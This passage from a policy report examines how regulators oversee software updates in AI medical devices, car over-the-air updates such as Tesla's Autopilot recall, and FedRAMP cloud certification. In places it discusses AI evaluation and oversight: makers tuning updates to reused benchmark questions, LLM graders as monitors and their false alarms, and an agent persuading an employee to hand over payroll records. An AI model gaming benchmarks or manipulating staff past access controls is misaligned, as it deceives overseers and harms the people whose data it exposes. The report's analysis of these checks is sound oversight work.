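The margin matters mainly because it would also have allowed a less sensitive version to pass. Ten points is about a quarter of version 1's sensitivity. A version that missed four of the 34 patients version 1 had found, and found no others, would have passed. The company based the margin on the lower end of version 1's confidence interval, 31.0%, which was 10 points below the measured sensitivity of 41.0%. This method rewards imprecision, because a smaller trial has a wider interval and therefore a more generous margin. A trial with four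 times as many patients would have produced a margin of about 5 points.

However, the plan's second rule required the new version, like version 1, to show a sensitivity significantly above 30% and a specificity significantly above 80%. If the company applied this rule to all 300 patients at the usual 5% level, an update had to flag at least 33 of the 83 patients with IPF, only one fewer than version 1. The 30% floor would then have been much stricter than the 10-point margin, though an official reading the plan could easily assume the opposite. Before approving a plan, a regulator could test the plan's rules on simulated good and bad updates to see which updates pass.

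Testing both versions on the original patients gave a fairly narrow interval from only 300 people. But the company already knew how version 1 had performed on these patients, which could have influenced version 2's design even though none of them were in the training data. The paper does not report how many candidate versions the company tried. The scans were collected between 2005 and 2018, so the study doesn't measure how either version performs with newer scanners or today's patients. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the study is not an independent external validation.

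The paper lists IMVARIA, the company that makes Fibresolve, among its authors' affiliations. Researchers can ask for the new model's outputs, but they can't easily rerun the comparison because the model's full design is proprietary and other groups control access to the scans. Nothing in the paper suggests that the company manipulated the results, but it had a reason to publish this success that a maker whose update failed would not have. This one case shows that a company can carry out a plan properly, but not how often companies do.

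### Why reports of harm miss a gradual decline

If a maker misjudges its own update, the FDA might learn of it from adverse-event reports. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices, and hospitals and patients can also send reports. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports for 823 FDA-cleared AI devices. It found 943 reports between 2010 and 2023, nearly all of them about a handful of devices, while most of the devices had none.

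This could mean that the devices are very safe, but the reports would look much the same if many of the devices were slowly getting worse. People file reports after noticing a particular event, such as a frozen screen or an injured patient, and a fall in accuracy does not produce that kind of event. Suppose a hospital has 120 patients a year with a certain disease, and the sensitivity of its software falls from 90% to 85%. The software now misses 18 patients a year instead of 12. Each miss looks like earlier ones, and a doctor also read the scan, so nobody has an obvious reason to blame the software. Even a hospital that counted every miss might attribute the extra six to chance.

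Babic and colleagues point out that the report forms were not designed for problems such as drift. Better forms would help with the problems people notice, but someone has to regularly compare a sample of the software's answers with the correct ones to find a gradual decline. *From Bench to Bedside* describes FDA draft guidance from 2025 that discusses monitoring plans that would detect drift, but again the maker would usually do the monitoring.

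### Pre-Cert: assessing the firm instead of the product

The FDA once tested a more radical approach, in which it assessed how well a firm developed and monitored its software. The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot began in 2017 with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit and Roche. A firm that did well would have faced a lighter review of each product, and perhaps none for low-risk products. Updates would have been easy because approval would have rested mostly on the firm's methods, not on any one version.

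The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022. It concluded that it could not adopt the approach under its existing legal powers, which require it to judge individual devices, and that Congress would have to change the law. The pilot also produced little evidence, because few suitable products came through it and the FDA could not make the participating companies supply the information it wanted. The FDA therefore never learned whether firms with good scores released safer updates.

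A few months later Congress passed section 515C, which gives companies less freedom than Pre-Cert would have. Even a firm with an excellent reputation has to list its changes and tests for each device.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

A plan works best when an update has a measurable target, such as sensitivity. Generative AI, which produces text or images, accepts almost any input and can give a different answer each time. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use it. According to the agency's page for the discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is not guidance, changes no policy and doesn't settle whether current law would allow its ideas. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

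There is almost no record for generative AI devices yet. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, but none with generative AI. However, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a blog post by a consultancy that helps companies win clearance, counts one device with a language model, cleared in December 2025. Its model handles the conversation, but a fixed protocol determines the medical content.

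**Repeat benchmarking.** The FDA is considering a battery of tests, modelled loosely on how doctors qualify, for skills such as recognising an emergency, staying within the product's purpose and admitting uncertainty. The maker would test the finished device, not just the underlying model. After an update, it would repeat the tests and compare the scores with those from before the first sale. This is close to an automated pass/fail check against a fixed baseline, and a change control plan could set its rules in advance.

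Reusing the same questions would let a maker tune its updates to them. Innolitics reports that the FDA also names contamination as a problem with public benchmarks, since their questions may be in a model's training data. New questions would avoid both problems but make it harder to compare scores between versions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA is considering whether independent third parties could maintain the test sets. They could keep the questions secret and run old versions of the model on new questions, which would solve much of the problem.

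The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks at approval if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with building monitoring systems, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before sale examines one version on one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted.

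The argument is strongest for products that change often, because evidence about the first version soon goes out of date. But monitoring finds failures only after they have reached patients, and it can be slow. Suppose independent clinicians review a random sample of a device's answers, one of the methods the FDA suggests. If serious errors rise from 1% to 2% of answers, the clinicians need to review roughly 800 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At 100 a month, that takes eight months. A regulator that accepts weaker evidence before sale should therefore specify in advance the sample size and the result that would take the product off the market.

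Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. The agency is trying something like this trade in a pilot called TEMPO, which, according to MedTech Dive, exempts some companies from authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use. One participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent. If the FDA publishes the results, they would be some of the first direct evidence on whether the trade is safe.

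**Supervisory software.** Reviewing thousands of conversations is expensive, so the FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of it. It would expect a language model that grades a device to be independent, as it would a human expert. Innolitics has proposed comparing a device's output each night with answers checked by another model, with engineers and radiologists auditing the grader and accepting more than 95% of its grades.

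A grader that good would still raise many false alarms. Suppose 1% of a device's answers contain a serious error and the grader is right 95% of the time on both good and bad answers. Out of 10,000 answers, it would flag 95 of the 100 bad ones and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so about five in six flags would be wrong. The total number of flags is more useful than any single flag. If the share of bad answers doubled to 2%, the total would rise from 590 to 680, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. But if an update to the grader made it wrongly flag 6% of good answers instead of 5%, the total would rise to 689 with no change in the device. People would have to check a sample of flagged and unflagged answers to find out whether the device or the grader had changed, so supervisory software can help determine when experts are needed but can't replace them.

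**Updates by model suppliers.** Covington reports that the FDA asks how device makers could detect and respond to a supplier's changes to its model, for instance through contracts or technical controls. A contract could require the supplier to keep a particular version available and to give notice before withdrawing it. Innolitics suggests running a fixed set of tests every night, which could catch an unannounced change if it affects the model's answers to those tests.

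The FDA also proposes a voluntary master file, in which a supplier would confidentially describe its model's design, its training data and its commitments to notify customers about updates. A device maker could refer to the file in its own application without seeing the confidential contents. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and the maker would still have to show that its device was safe. The FDA recognises that suppliers have limited incentive to disclose such information. A large AI company that earns little from medical devices might not file one, and the device maker would then have to detect changes through its own tests.

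Nobody has settled who should do this monitoring. MedTech Dive reported that in an earlier FDA consultation on AI devices in real use, patients asked for stronger reporting after sale, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and device companies opposed new requirements. The 2026 paper drew more than 500 comments, which RAPS's *GenAI* describes as offering a wide variety of advice. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer who spoke to MedTech Dive, expects the FDA to rely heavily on the companies to provide updates.

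### Similar plans in Europe and Japan

The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles for change control plans in 2023. Under these principles, planned changes should be clearly defined and verifiable, as Khan and Saeed note. The AI Act's exemption for planned changes, in Article 43(4), resembles the American scheme, but EU device law has had no equivalent. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the device rules to let a maker agree on a change control plan with its notified body. The revision needs the approval of both the European Parliament and the EU's member governments to become law. Makers would then agree on plans with private companies they pay rather than with a public agency, so the strictness of plans could vary between notified bodies.

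Japan has had its own version, IDATEN, since 2020. The authorities confirm a maker's change plan, and the maker can then make the planned changes without applying for a new approval. Unlike an American maker, it must notify the authorities before each change, and they can order it to stop if the change does not follow the plan. The notice relies on the maker's own account of the update, but it gives the regulator a list of every update made under a plan and a chance to ask for the test data before the update affects patients. If the FDA required these notices, it could pick some updates at random, retest them independently and start to measure how often makers wrongly pass their own updates.

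## Vehicles: the record of over-the-air updates

Carmakers can use the mobile network to update the software in millions of cars they have already sold. Under UN rules, which the EU, Britain and Japan apply, an authority certifies the maker's procedures for updates and examines an individual update only if it affects an existing approval. Chinese makers must file updates with the government and need permission for some of them. American makers need no permission, and the regulator steps in if it suspects a defect.

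### Certifying the update process

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) took effect in January 2021, and the EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. UNECE is the UN commission that hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules. The regulation builds on type approval, in which a public authority approves a vehicle design before sale. It covers updates in a workshop as well as those sent over the air, and it works as follows:

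1. The authority, or a testing body acting for it, audits the maker's software update management system. This is the set of procedures for choosing which cars get an update, checking that it is compatible with them, protecting it from tampering and keeping records. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years.
2. The maker gives the software behind each approved system an identification number, the RXSWIN. Steering comes under UN Regulation 79, so its number begins with "RX79", as the testing company UL Solutions explains. The maker must be able to show which software versions the number stands for.
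3. Before each update, the maker assesses and records whether the update affects an approved system, adds or changes a function, or affects safe driving in some other way.
4. If the update affects an approval, the maker applies to the authority, which can ask for new tests before it extends the approval or grants a new one. The maker then changes the RXSWIN. Otherwise it can release the update without asking.

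The maker therefore decides which updates the authority sees. For example, it might retrain the network that recognises vehicles ahead, and the new version might stay within every limit in the steering approval but be worse at detecting a fire engine parked in the lane. If the maker records that the approval is unaffected, the RXSWIN stays the same, and an inspector who reads it from the car won't know that anything has changed without going through the maker's records.

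A certificate under Regulation 156 covers how the maker handles updates, not how well the car drives afterwards, so it sets no performance requirement, unlike a change control plan for a medical device. The FDA's abandoned Pre-Cert pilot was similar, although under Regulation 156 the car itself still needs an approval. The regulation also doesn't require authorities to publish how often makers misclassify updates, so there is no public error rate after five years of use.

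The rules for updating cars already on the road are still unsettled. Type approval law governs a design before sale. After sale, each car falls under national registration law. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, asked countries to harmonise their registration laws so that makers could update registered cars in ways that affect an approval. A newer version of Regulation 156 deals with such updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, UN experts interpret this version as requiring an RXSWIN for every approval that the maker assesses during an update, unless the maker plans no updates for that system. GlobalAutoRegs also records that in May 2026 the experts were still discussing how to number approvals after software updates.

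### Filing and permission in China

China's industry ministry (MIIT) and its market regulator (SAMR) issued a joint notice on connected cars on 25 February 2025, according to CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*. The notice's official annex, *智能网联汽车产品准入、召回及软件在线升级管理与技术指南*, is a technical guide to approval, recalls and updates. Under the guide, makers file updates with both authorities, MIIT for product approval and SAMR for recalls. Each update needs a unique identifier and a record of its purpose, its expected effects, and the systems and settings it changes. The maker must also explain the changes to the car's owner and get consent before installing them.

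For the filing itself, the guide refers makers to earlier rules, including opinions that MIIT issued in 2021. Those opinions set three levels of control:

| What the update does | What the maker must do first |
|---|---|
| Any over-the-air update | Check that the car still meets legal and technical requirements, and file the update with MIIT |
| Changes technical parameters for safety, energy saving, environmental protection or theft prevention | Report the change to MIIT in advance |
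| Adds or changes an automated driving function | Get MIIT's approval |

The 2025 guide mainly covers driver assistance, in which a person must supervise the car all the time, so many of these updates need only a filing. But the consultation draft of MIIT and SAMR's notice, *关于进一步加强智能网联汽车准入、召回及软件在线升级管理的通知*, added driver-assistance data to the table of technical parameters that officials check when they approve a car. An update that changed one of those values could then need more than a filing.

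Like Japan's notices for medical devices, the filings list updates for officials but rely on the maker's own description. Software could check that the listed parameters match the type of control the maker has claimed, but it could not detect omitted parameters, although the guide requires complete and truthful information.

### American makers certify themselves

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can question the certification afterwards. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified the car that same day (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

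A carmaker can release an update without telling NHTSA. If the maker or the agency later concludes that the cars have a safety defect, the maker must recall them and fix the defect for free, possibly with another update. Recalls are therefore the main public evidence of whether updates do what their makers intended.

### The Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead. The driver must watch the road throughout. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. Its investigators reviewed 956 crashes and set 489 aside because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the remaining 467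 included 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died.

Many of the drivers had time to react. Investigators could determine how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 crashes in which a Tesla hit something in its path. In 59 of those crashes, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). The agency concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive.

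In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars and fixed them with an over-the-air update, so no owner had to visit a workshop. The update enlarged the warnings on some models and moved them to a more visible place. It checked drivers' attention more strictly just after they switched Autopilot on and when they were near traffic controls off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. A new setting let drivers start Autopilot with one pull of the lever instead of two. With this setting on, a driver who accidentally overrode the steering would also switch off the cruise control, which would noticeably slow the car.

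By January 2026 Tesla had installed the update on 2,007,492 cars, or nearly 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Recalls that need a workshop visit rarely come close to that rate. But the figure counts installations, and the one-pull setting is off by default on the updated cars, so a car can count as repaired even if its driver has never used that part of the repair.

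### Did the update work?

On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened another into whether the update had fixed the problem (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). By then it knew of 20 relevant crashes in updated cars, none with a recorded injury. The table compares them with the earlier crashes.

| Type of crash | January 2018 to August 2022 | August 2022 to August 2023 | Updated cars, December 2023 to April 2024 |
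|---|---|---|---|
| Car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 143 | 68 | 9 |
| Car lost grip and left the road | 53 | 92 | 6 |
| Driver apparently switched off Autosteer by accident | 55 | 56 | 5 |
| Total | 251 | 216 | 20 |

The average fell from about 18 crashes a month in the middle period to between four and five in the last one. This drop doesn't establish that the update was a great success, because the last count was preliminary and left out cars that did not yet have the update. Tesla had also released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes. The 20 crashes don't show that the update failed, either, since no warning system would prevent every crash.

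A fair comparison needs crashes per mile. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) asked Tesla for the miles driven with Autopilot each week, separately for cars with and without the update. Even with these figures, the comparison is limited, because owners who install updates late may drive differently from those who install them at once, and Tesla learns mainly of crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police report.

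In its own tests, which did not rely on Tesla's data, the agency covered the cabin camera and found no difference in when the sequence of warnings began before and after the update. This is direct evidence that the update did not make those warnings start sooner when the camera was covered, but it doesn't show how the system behaves when the camera can see the driver.

Tesla also kept changing the repair after the recall, adjusting the sensitivity and timing of the stricter attention checks that follow activation. NHTSA therefore has to assess a series of versions, much as a regulator would under an automated gate, but without a fixed reference to compare them against. The inquiry still appears to be open more than two and a half years later, and by the time it ends, few Teslas may still run the software it examined.

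### Other repairs by update

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled its cars in December 2025 because they could pass school buses that had flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. It said it had finished updating all affected cars in November 2025. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after the update, and in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the update was adequate. A car should never pass a bus in these conditions, so repeated violations are fairly good evidence that the repair was inadequate, even without a rate per mile. A badly chosen test could also pass a bad update. With the original defect, the cars sometimes slowed or stopped before driving on, so a test that only checked whether a car stopped would have missed the fault.

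In March 2026, investigators in another NHTSA inquiry still had no information on when Tesla had released an update to its Full Self-Driving (FSD) system or which cars had it, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). FSD is more capable than Autopilot but also needs constant supervision. It relies on cameras, and should warn the driver if they are blinded by glare or dust. Tesla started work on the update, a better warning system, in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash to the agency. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes under review. That July the agency asked for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Under Regulation 156 an authority could have asked for Tesla's records of the update, and China's filing rules would have required details of it at the time.

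In July 2026 NHTSA closed a four-year inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing the low hazard it had found (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). Reports of the problem had dropped sharply after software updates, according to an AI-generated summary from the OECD, *US Regulators Close Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation After AI Software Updates* (2026). The updates may well have worked, but regulators tend to open inquiries when complaints are unusually frequent, so complaints would often fall afterwards even without updates.

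NHTSA also closed an inquiry into Smart Summon, which moves a parked Tesla to its driver, after Tesla released six updates. *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026) quotes the agency's warning that closing the case does not mean it found no defect. A developer that used closed inquiries as examples of safe updates, for instance to train an automated gate, would be mislabelling them.

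### Successive versions of driver assistance in Europe

The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, issues the approvals that allow Tesla to sell its cars across the EU. European steering rules have long limited driver-assistance systems, including how sharply they may steer and how they may change lanes. In 2019 Tesla sent European owners an update that restricted Autopilot further to comply with a revision of those rules. Since September 2024 a separate UN regulation on driver assistance, Regulation 171, has set requirements for more capable systems. Later amendments allow systems to do more on motorways without waiting for the driver's command.

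A maker whose system does not fit the rules can ask a national authority for an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's type approval law. The maker must show that the new technology is at least as safe as the rules require. The authority can then grant a provisional approval for its own country. Other countries may accept that approval while the European Commission and the member states decide whether to authorise it across the EU. Tesla used this process with the RDW for FSD. In the United States, about 3.2 million cars had FSD by March 2026, and Tesla had needed no federal approval for any version.

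European drivers have therefore received new functions later, and sometimes in a weaker form. This protects them from dangerous new functions but also delays helpful ones. Comparing crash rates in Europe and America would not show which effect is larger, because roads, driving habits and crash reporting differ too.

### Monitoring automated vehicles after approval

When a car drives itself, regulators cannot rely on a driver to catch its mistakes. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane without constant supervision. An authority audits the maker's procedures for finding and controlling risks, from design through use. The maker must also run regular internal audits, monitor cars after sale, and report serious incidents to the authority.

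UN negotiators have prepared a broader regulation for automated driving. It combines a safety management audit with a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe), tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring and reporting once the cars are in use. The negotiators scheduled the final vote for June 2026. UN vehicle regulations take effect at least six months after countries receive formal notice, so this one could not become binding before about the start of 2027, even if adopted on schedule.

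Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further in setting a standard for performance on the road. Its safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company takes legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it withholds or falsifies certain safety information. The government must also monitor how the vehicles perform and publish its conclusions. It plans to start pilot services from 2026 and the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

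Software could do much of the routine work under these schemes, such as collecting incident data and flagging a version that brakes hard unusually often. But it would rely mostly on data from the company, which can be incomplete. In 2023, for example, the robotaxi firm Cruise gave NHTSA an incomplete account of a serious crash. Someone would also have to turn a standard like "careful and competent" into a number before a program could check it.

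### What a certified process leaves unmeasured

The record supports certifying a maker's update process for some purposes. An authority can check in advance that a maker knows which software each car runs, installs updates safely and can restore the old version if an installation fails. The American cases show why makers need to know which software each car runs, since NHTSA could not say which Teslas had the new visibility warnings. The Autopilot update would probably have passed such an audit easily, because Tesla delivered it to nearly every car, but NHTSA still had to investigate whether it made drivers more attentive.

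Answering that question requires a comparison group, however complete the records are. A maker could create one by sending an update to a randomly chosen half of its cars first. Drivers in both groups would then face the same winter and hear the same news, and the groups would have the same mix of early and late installers. If Tesla had done this with the 2023 update, when there were about 18 relevant crashes a month, it would have needed about five months to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the risk. Detecting a one-fifth reduction with the same probability would have taken more than three years.

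Few regulators would leave a million cars without a safety repair for five months. Routine updates are a better place to start, because makers often release them in stages anyway. An authority could require makers to pick the cars for each stage at random as a condition of the process certificate, though Regulation 156 does not. Makers could get faster answers by counting common events such as hard braking, but they would have to choose the measure carefully. For example, NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly counts of its warnings to drivers, but a stricter system will produce more warnings even if drivers are paying closer attention.

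## Cloud services: automated evidence in US government authorisation

Cloud companies that sell to the US government are starting to share evidence about their updates as data that software can read, whereas carmakers keep most of theirs in their own files. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services, meaning software and storage that customers use over the internet, so that each agency doesn't have to start from scratch. Each agency still decides whether to use a service. FedRAMP recently renamed its "authorisations" as "certifications" because, according to its *What's Changing in 2026*, too many people believed that an authorisation meant the whole government had accepted the risk.

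### The paper process

*Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025) describes the older process, known as Rev5, in which a company writes a security plan explaining how it meets each security control in a federal catalogue. The plan is often 800 to more than 1,000 pages long. An outside assessor audits the plan's claims, an agency authorises the service, and further assessments follow every year.

FedRAMP (2025), reviewing its own record, said the whole process took two to three years for a company that could find an agency to sponsor it. The final review alone took more than a year, and only about 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. Companies also needed permission for significant changes. A software trade group that wanted faster approvals said in 2023 that getting permission took 4 to 12 months per request, and FedRAMP agreed that the requests had become a bottleneck. Many companies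 built separate government versions of their products, which FedRAMP describes as worse and more expensive than the commercial ones.

No reliable figure exists for what the process costs. In January 2026 FedRAMP proposed collecting assessment prices to show the true cost, according to Lazarus Alliance's *What the 2026 FedRAMP RFCs Mean for Cloud Providers*. Without those prices, nobody can calculate how much money automation saves.

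FedRAMP also became much faster before it automated anything. In the year to September 2025 it authorised 131 services under the old rules, having planned for 50, and cut the final review to under 30 days. It did this by moving nearly all its staff to the backlog and by requiring the final review only to make sure that agencies understood the risks, not to eliminate them. Any estimate of what automation achieved has to use this faster paper process as its baseline.

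### How FedRAMP 20x works

The government announced an automated alternative, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025 and opened it to all cloud companies in the summer of 2026. It works as follows:

1. The company chooses a certification class, from A (entry level) to D (the most demanding). Class C is for common business services that a whole agency might use, as Bennet (2026), in *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification*, explains.
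2. The company demonstrates more than 40 "key security indicators", which are outcomes such as limiting network traffic or logging every change. Class C requires at least two automated checks for each indicator, and the company must keep at least six months of results.
3. The company submits the evidence in a standard file format, having confirmed within the previous week that it is current.
4. An independent assessor examines the service before the company applies and every year afterwards.
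5. FedRAMP's staff question the company and the assessor, then decide whether to certify the service.
6. Each agency decides whether to use it, and the company keeps publishing reports on its security.

An assessor checks that a security measure is in place and that it works. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) gives the example of a firewall, which blocks unwanted network traffic. The assessor first confirms that the blocking rules are in place, then that the firewall actually blocks traffic. Screenshots aren't enough for either check, so the assessor must examine the settings and, where appropriate, the code. Assessors no longer recommend for or against certification.

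The evidence files use JSON, a text format that gives every value a label. FedRAMP publishes schemas, which list the fields a file must contain and the form each should take, so a program can instantly reject a file with a missing field. The program can't detect false values, so a file that lists zero unencrypted disks is valid even if the company has fifty. Companies still certified under Rev5 must also replace Word and Excel templates with JSON or, in some cases, OSCAL, a format that NIST developed for security controls.

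FedRAMP also publishes its own rules in JSON. Schellman, a firm that assesses cloud companies, warns that anyone reading the rules manually will find that some refer to others, and suggests giving the rules to a software tool instead. If a company and its assessor use the same tool, they may miss the same requirement.

In FedRAMP 20x, software collects most of the evidence, but people still judge it, because FedRAMP sets few numerical thresholds. According to FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators*, it is "intentionally vague" about what a company should do for each indicator, since services differ so much. The company picks its own metrics, as in ETSI's design for continuous auditing. A company that falls partly short on an indicator doesn't automatically fail, according to Teuscher.

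### What was hard to automate

FedRAMP aimed to automate the checks for at least 80% of requirements. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the second pilot required automated checks for at least 70% of indicators. Teuscher, who led several submissions to the first pilot, needed only one or two full-time engineers, but some indicators still required manual checks. His team could build on earlier audits, and he had worked for a company that sells compliance software.

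One of the harder indicators was whether a company had enough staff and budget for security. FedRAMP accepted the company's own statement in the first pilot, but for the second it wanted automated evidence that security staff took part in everyday operations. Software can count how often a security engineer approves changes, but that count doesn't show whether the engineer read them.

The current list, in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), also includes whether executives support the company's security goals. Under FedRAMP's certification rules (2026), a Class C company needs two automated checks for this too. The company might record executives' attendance at security meetings and their spending approvals, but neither record would show what they would do if a repair delayed a profitable product.

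Requiring two checks helps most when they use different sources. If both rely on the same list of servers and the list omits a server, both will miss it.

### The pilots

| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April to September 2025 | November 2025 to March 2026 |
| Security level | Low | Moderate |
| Complete submissions | 26 | 14 |
| Initial authorisations | 12 or 13 | 8 |
| Time to the first authorisations | About two months after submissions opened | Under four months after the pilot began |

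The figures for authorisations come from FedRAMP's *Timeline*, except that FedRAMP's 2025 review counted 13 in the first pilot. More followed in both cases.

Human reviewers limited the pace of authorisation. FedRAMP finished only 13 of the 26 reviews during the first pilot because more companies applied than it expected, according to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*. A government shutdown then prevented its staff from meeting companies for six weeks. Automated checks could have kept running during the shutdown, but nobody was available to act on the results.

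Assessors liked working closely with FedRAMP in the second pilot but didn't know how deeply or widely to test, as FedRAMP (2026) acknowledges. Two assessors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same service. Reviews went faster when companies used consistent file formats, defined what would count as a failure, and had the assessor read the code behind the automated checks. Reading the code is also a good safeguard because software can depart from its written rules, as AEGIS did.

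FedRAMP concluded from the first pilot that the new approach improves security, but the pilots are better evidence that companies can produce the data than that security improved. Testing that claim would require assessing the same services under both the old and new approaches and comparing how many planted or known weaknesses each found. The participants were also volunteers, and FedRAMP limited the second pilot to priority AI services, companies that had passed the first pilot, and a few other products it considered critical.

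The strongest recent criticism is of the paper-based process. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that Microsoft failed for years to explain fully how one of its government cloud products protected data moving between servers. Federal reviewers said they lacked confidence in assessing its security, but FedRAMP authorised it. A schema check could have flagged a missing document on the first day, but it would not have stopped officials from making an exception.

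Dudley and Burke also point out that companies hire and pay the assessors who examine them. FedRAMP 20x largely keeps this arrangement, since FedRAMP carries out the independent assessment itself only in very rare cases. FedRAMP does run one small test that doesn't depend on the company's data. Every quarter it sends messages to companies' security inboxes, and a company that doesn't receive and deal with them can lose its certification.

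### From asking permission to giving notice

A White House budget office memo from 2024 told FedRAMP to let companies make changes without advance approval. FedRAMP offered this option to existing Rev5 services in February 2026 (*Delivering Significant Change*, 2026), and the new rules become compulsory in January 2027. The company sorts each significant change into one of the types in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026).

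| Type of change | Example | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | An ordinary security patch | No notice |
| Adaptive | A new model in an approved AI service, if no federal customer data goes to a new service | Notify agencies within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | A new AI feature that trains on federal customer data | Notify agencies 30 and 10 business days before starting, and again afterwards |
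| Change of class | A move from Class B to Class C | Apply for a new certification |

In an emergency, the company can make any of the first three kinds of change and send the paperwork later. It must keep records of how it classified its changes, and FedRAMP can ask to see them. FedRAMP can also make a company go back to seeking approval in advance, as part of a formal plan to correct its failings. These powers give companies a reason to classify changes honestly, if FedRAMP checks enough records to catch those that don't.

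The rules treat AI updates according to where the data goes. Suppose an agency's staff use an AI assistant to look up disability benefit rules, and the supplier adds a new model that runs on the same servers. The agency may hear about it two weeks later. The notice must describe the effect on customers and any new security risks, but the supplier doesn't have to test whether the new model misstates the benefit rules more often than the old one. That may be reasonable for a security programme, as long as the agency doesn't assume that someone else has tested the answers.

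### AI services in late 2026

FedRAMP gave AI services priority from August 2025 and added ChatGPT to its priority list that September. Around 2 November 2026, Perplexity, an AI search company, became the first company to earn a full Class C certification under 20x. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports seven Class A certifications by then. Google's Gemini for Government had a pilot certification in Class B, and ChatGPT had one in Class C. Nearly 100 products had begun the process, including one from Anthropic.

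The old route closes to new applicants on 11 June 2027, and FedRAMP is still working out the pilot requirements for Class D. It believes agencies already use the pilot products widely but admits it lacks the data to show this.

The indicators cover matters such as access, logging, backups and staff training, and none of them measures whether an AI system's answers are accurate. Perplexity, though, called its certification a step in its commitment to giving public servants accurate AI.

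### Configuration facts and behavioural judgements

Software can check whether a company has encrypted a disk by reading the system's settings. But assessing whether a chatbot gives safe advice requires judgement, because someone has to choose which questions to ask it and decide which answers are safe.

The two also differ in how much of the system a test can cover. A program can confirm that all 4,000 disks in a company's cloud account are encrypted. If experts review 4,000 chatbot answers and find none dangerous, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of about one in 1,300 on the rate of dangerous answers, and only for similar questions. A disk also stays encrypted until someone changes it, and a log should show the change. A new model can change the answers to every question at once, while the log records only a new version number.

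Many requirements for AI systems contain some of each.

| Requirement | Configuration fact | Behavioural judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The system keeps records of its use | Logging is on, and a test event appears in the log | Whether the records would let an investigator explain a failure |
| The company runs the approved model | The model file's digital fingerprint matches the approved one | None |
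| Users know they are talking to a machine | The screen displays a fixed notice | Whether the chatbot admits it when a user asks |
| A person can stop the system | The stop control works | Whether that person would notice a problem in time |
| An agent cannot open payroll records | The agent's account has no access | Whether it could persuade an employee to send them |
| A chatbot gives safe medical advice | None | The whole requirement |

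Even a configuration check is only as reliable as whoever runs it. If the company runs the program that checks the model's fingerprint, a regulator has to either trust the company or use something like attestation, in which secure hardware signs a statement about what it ran.

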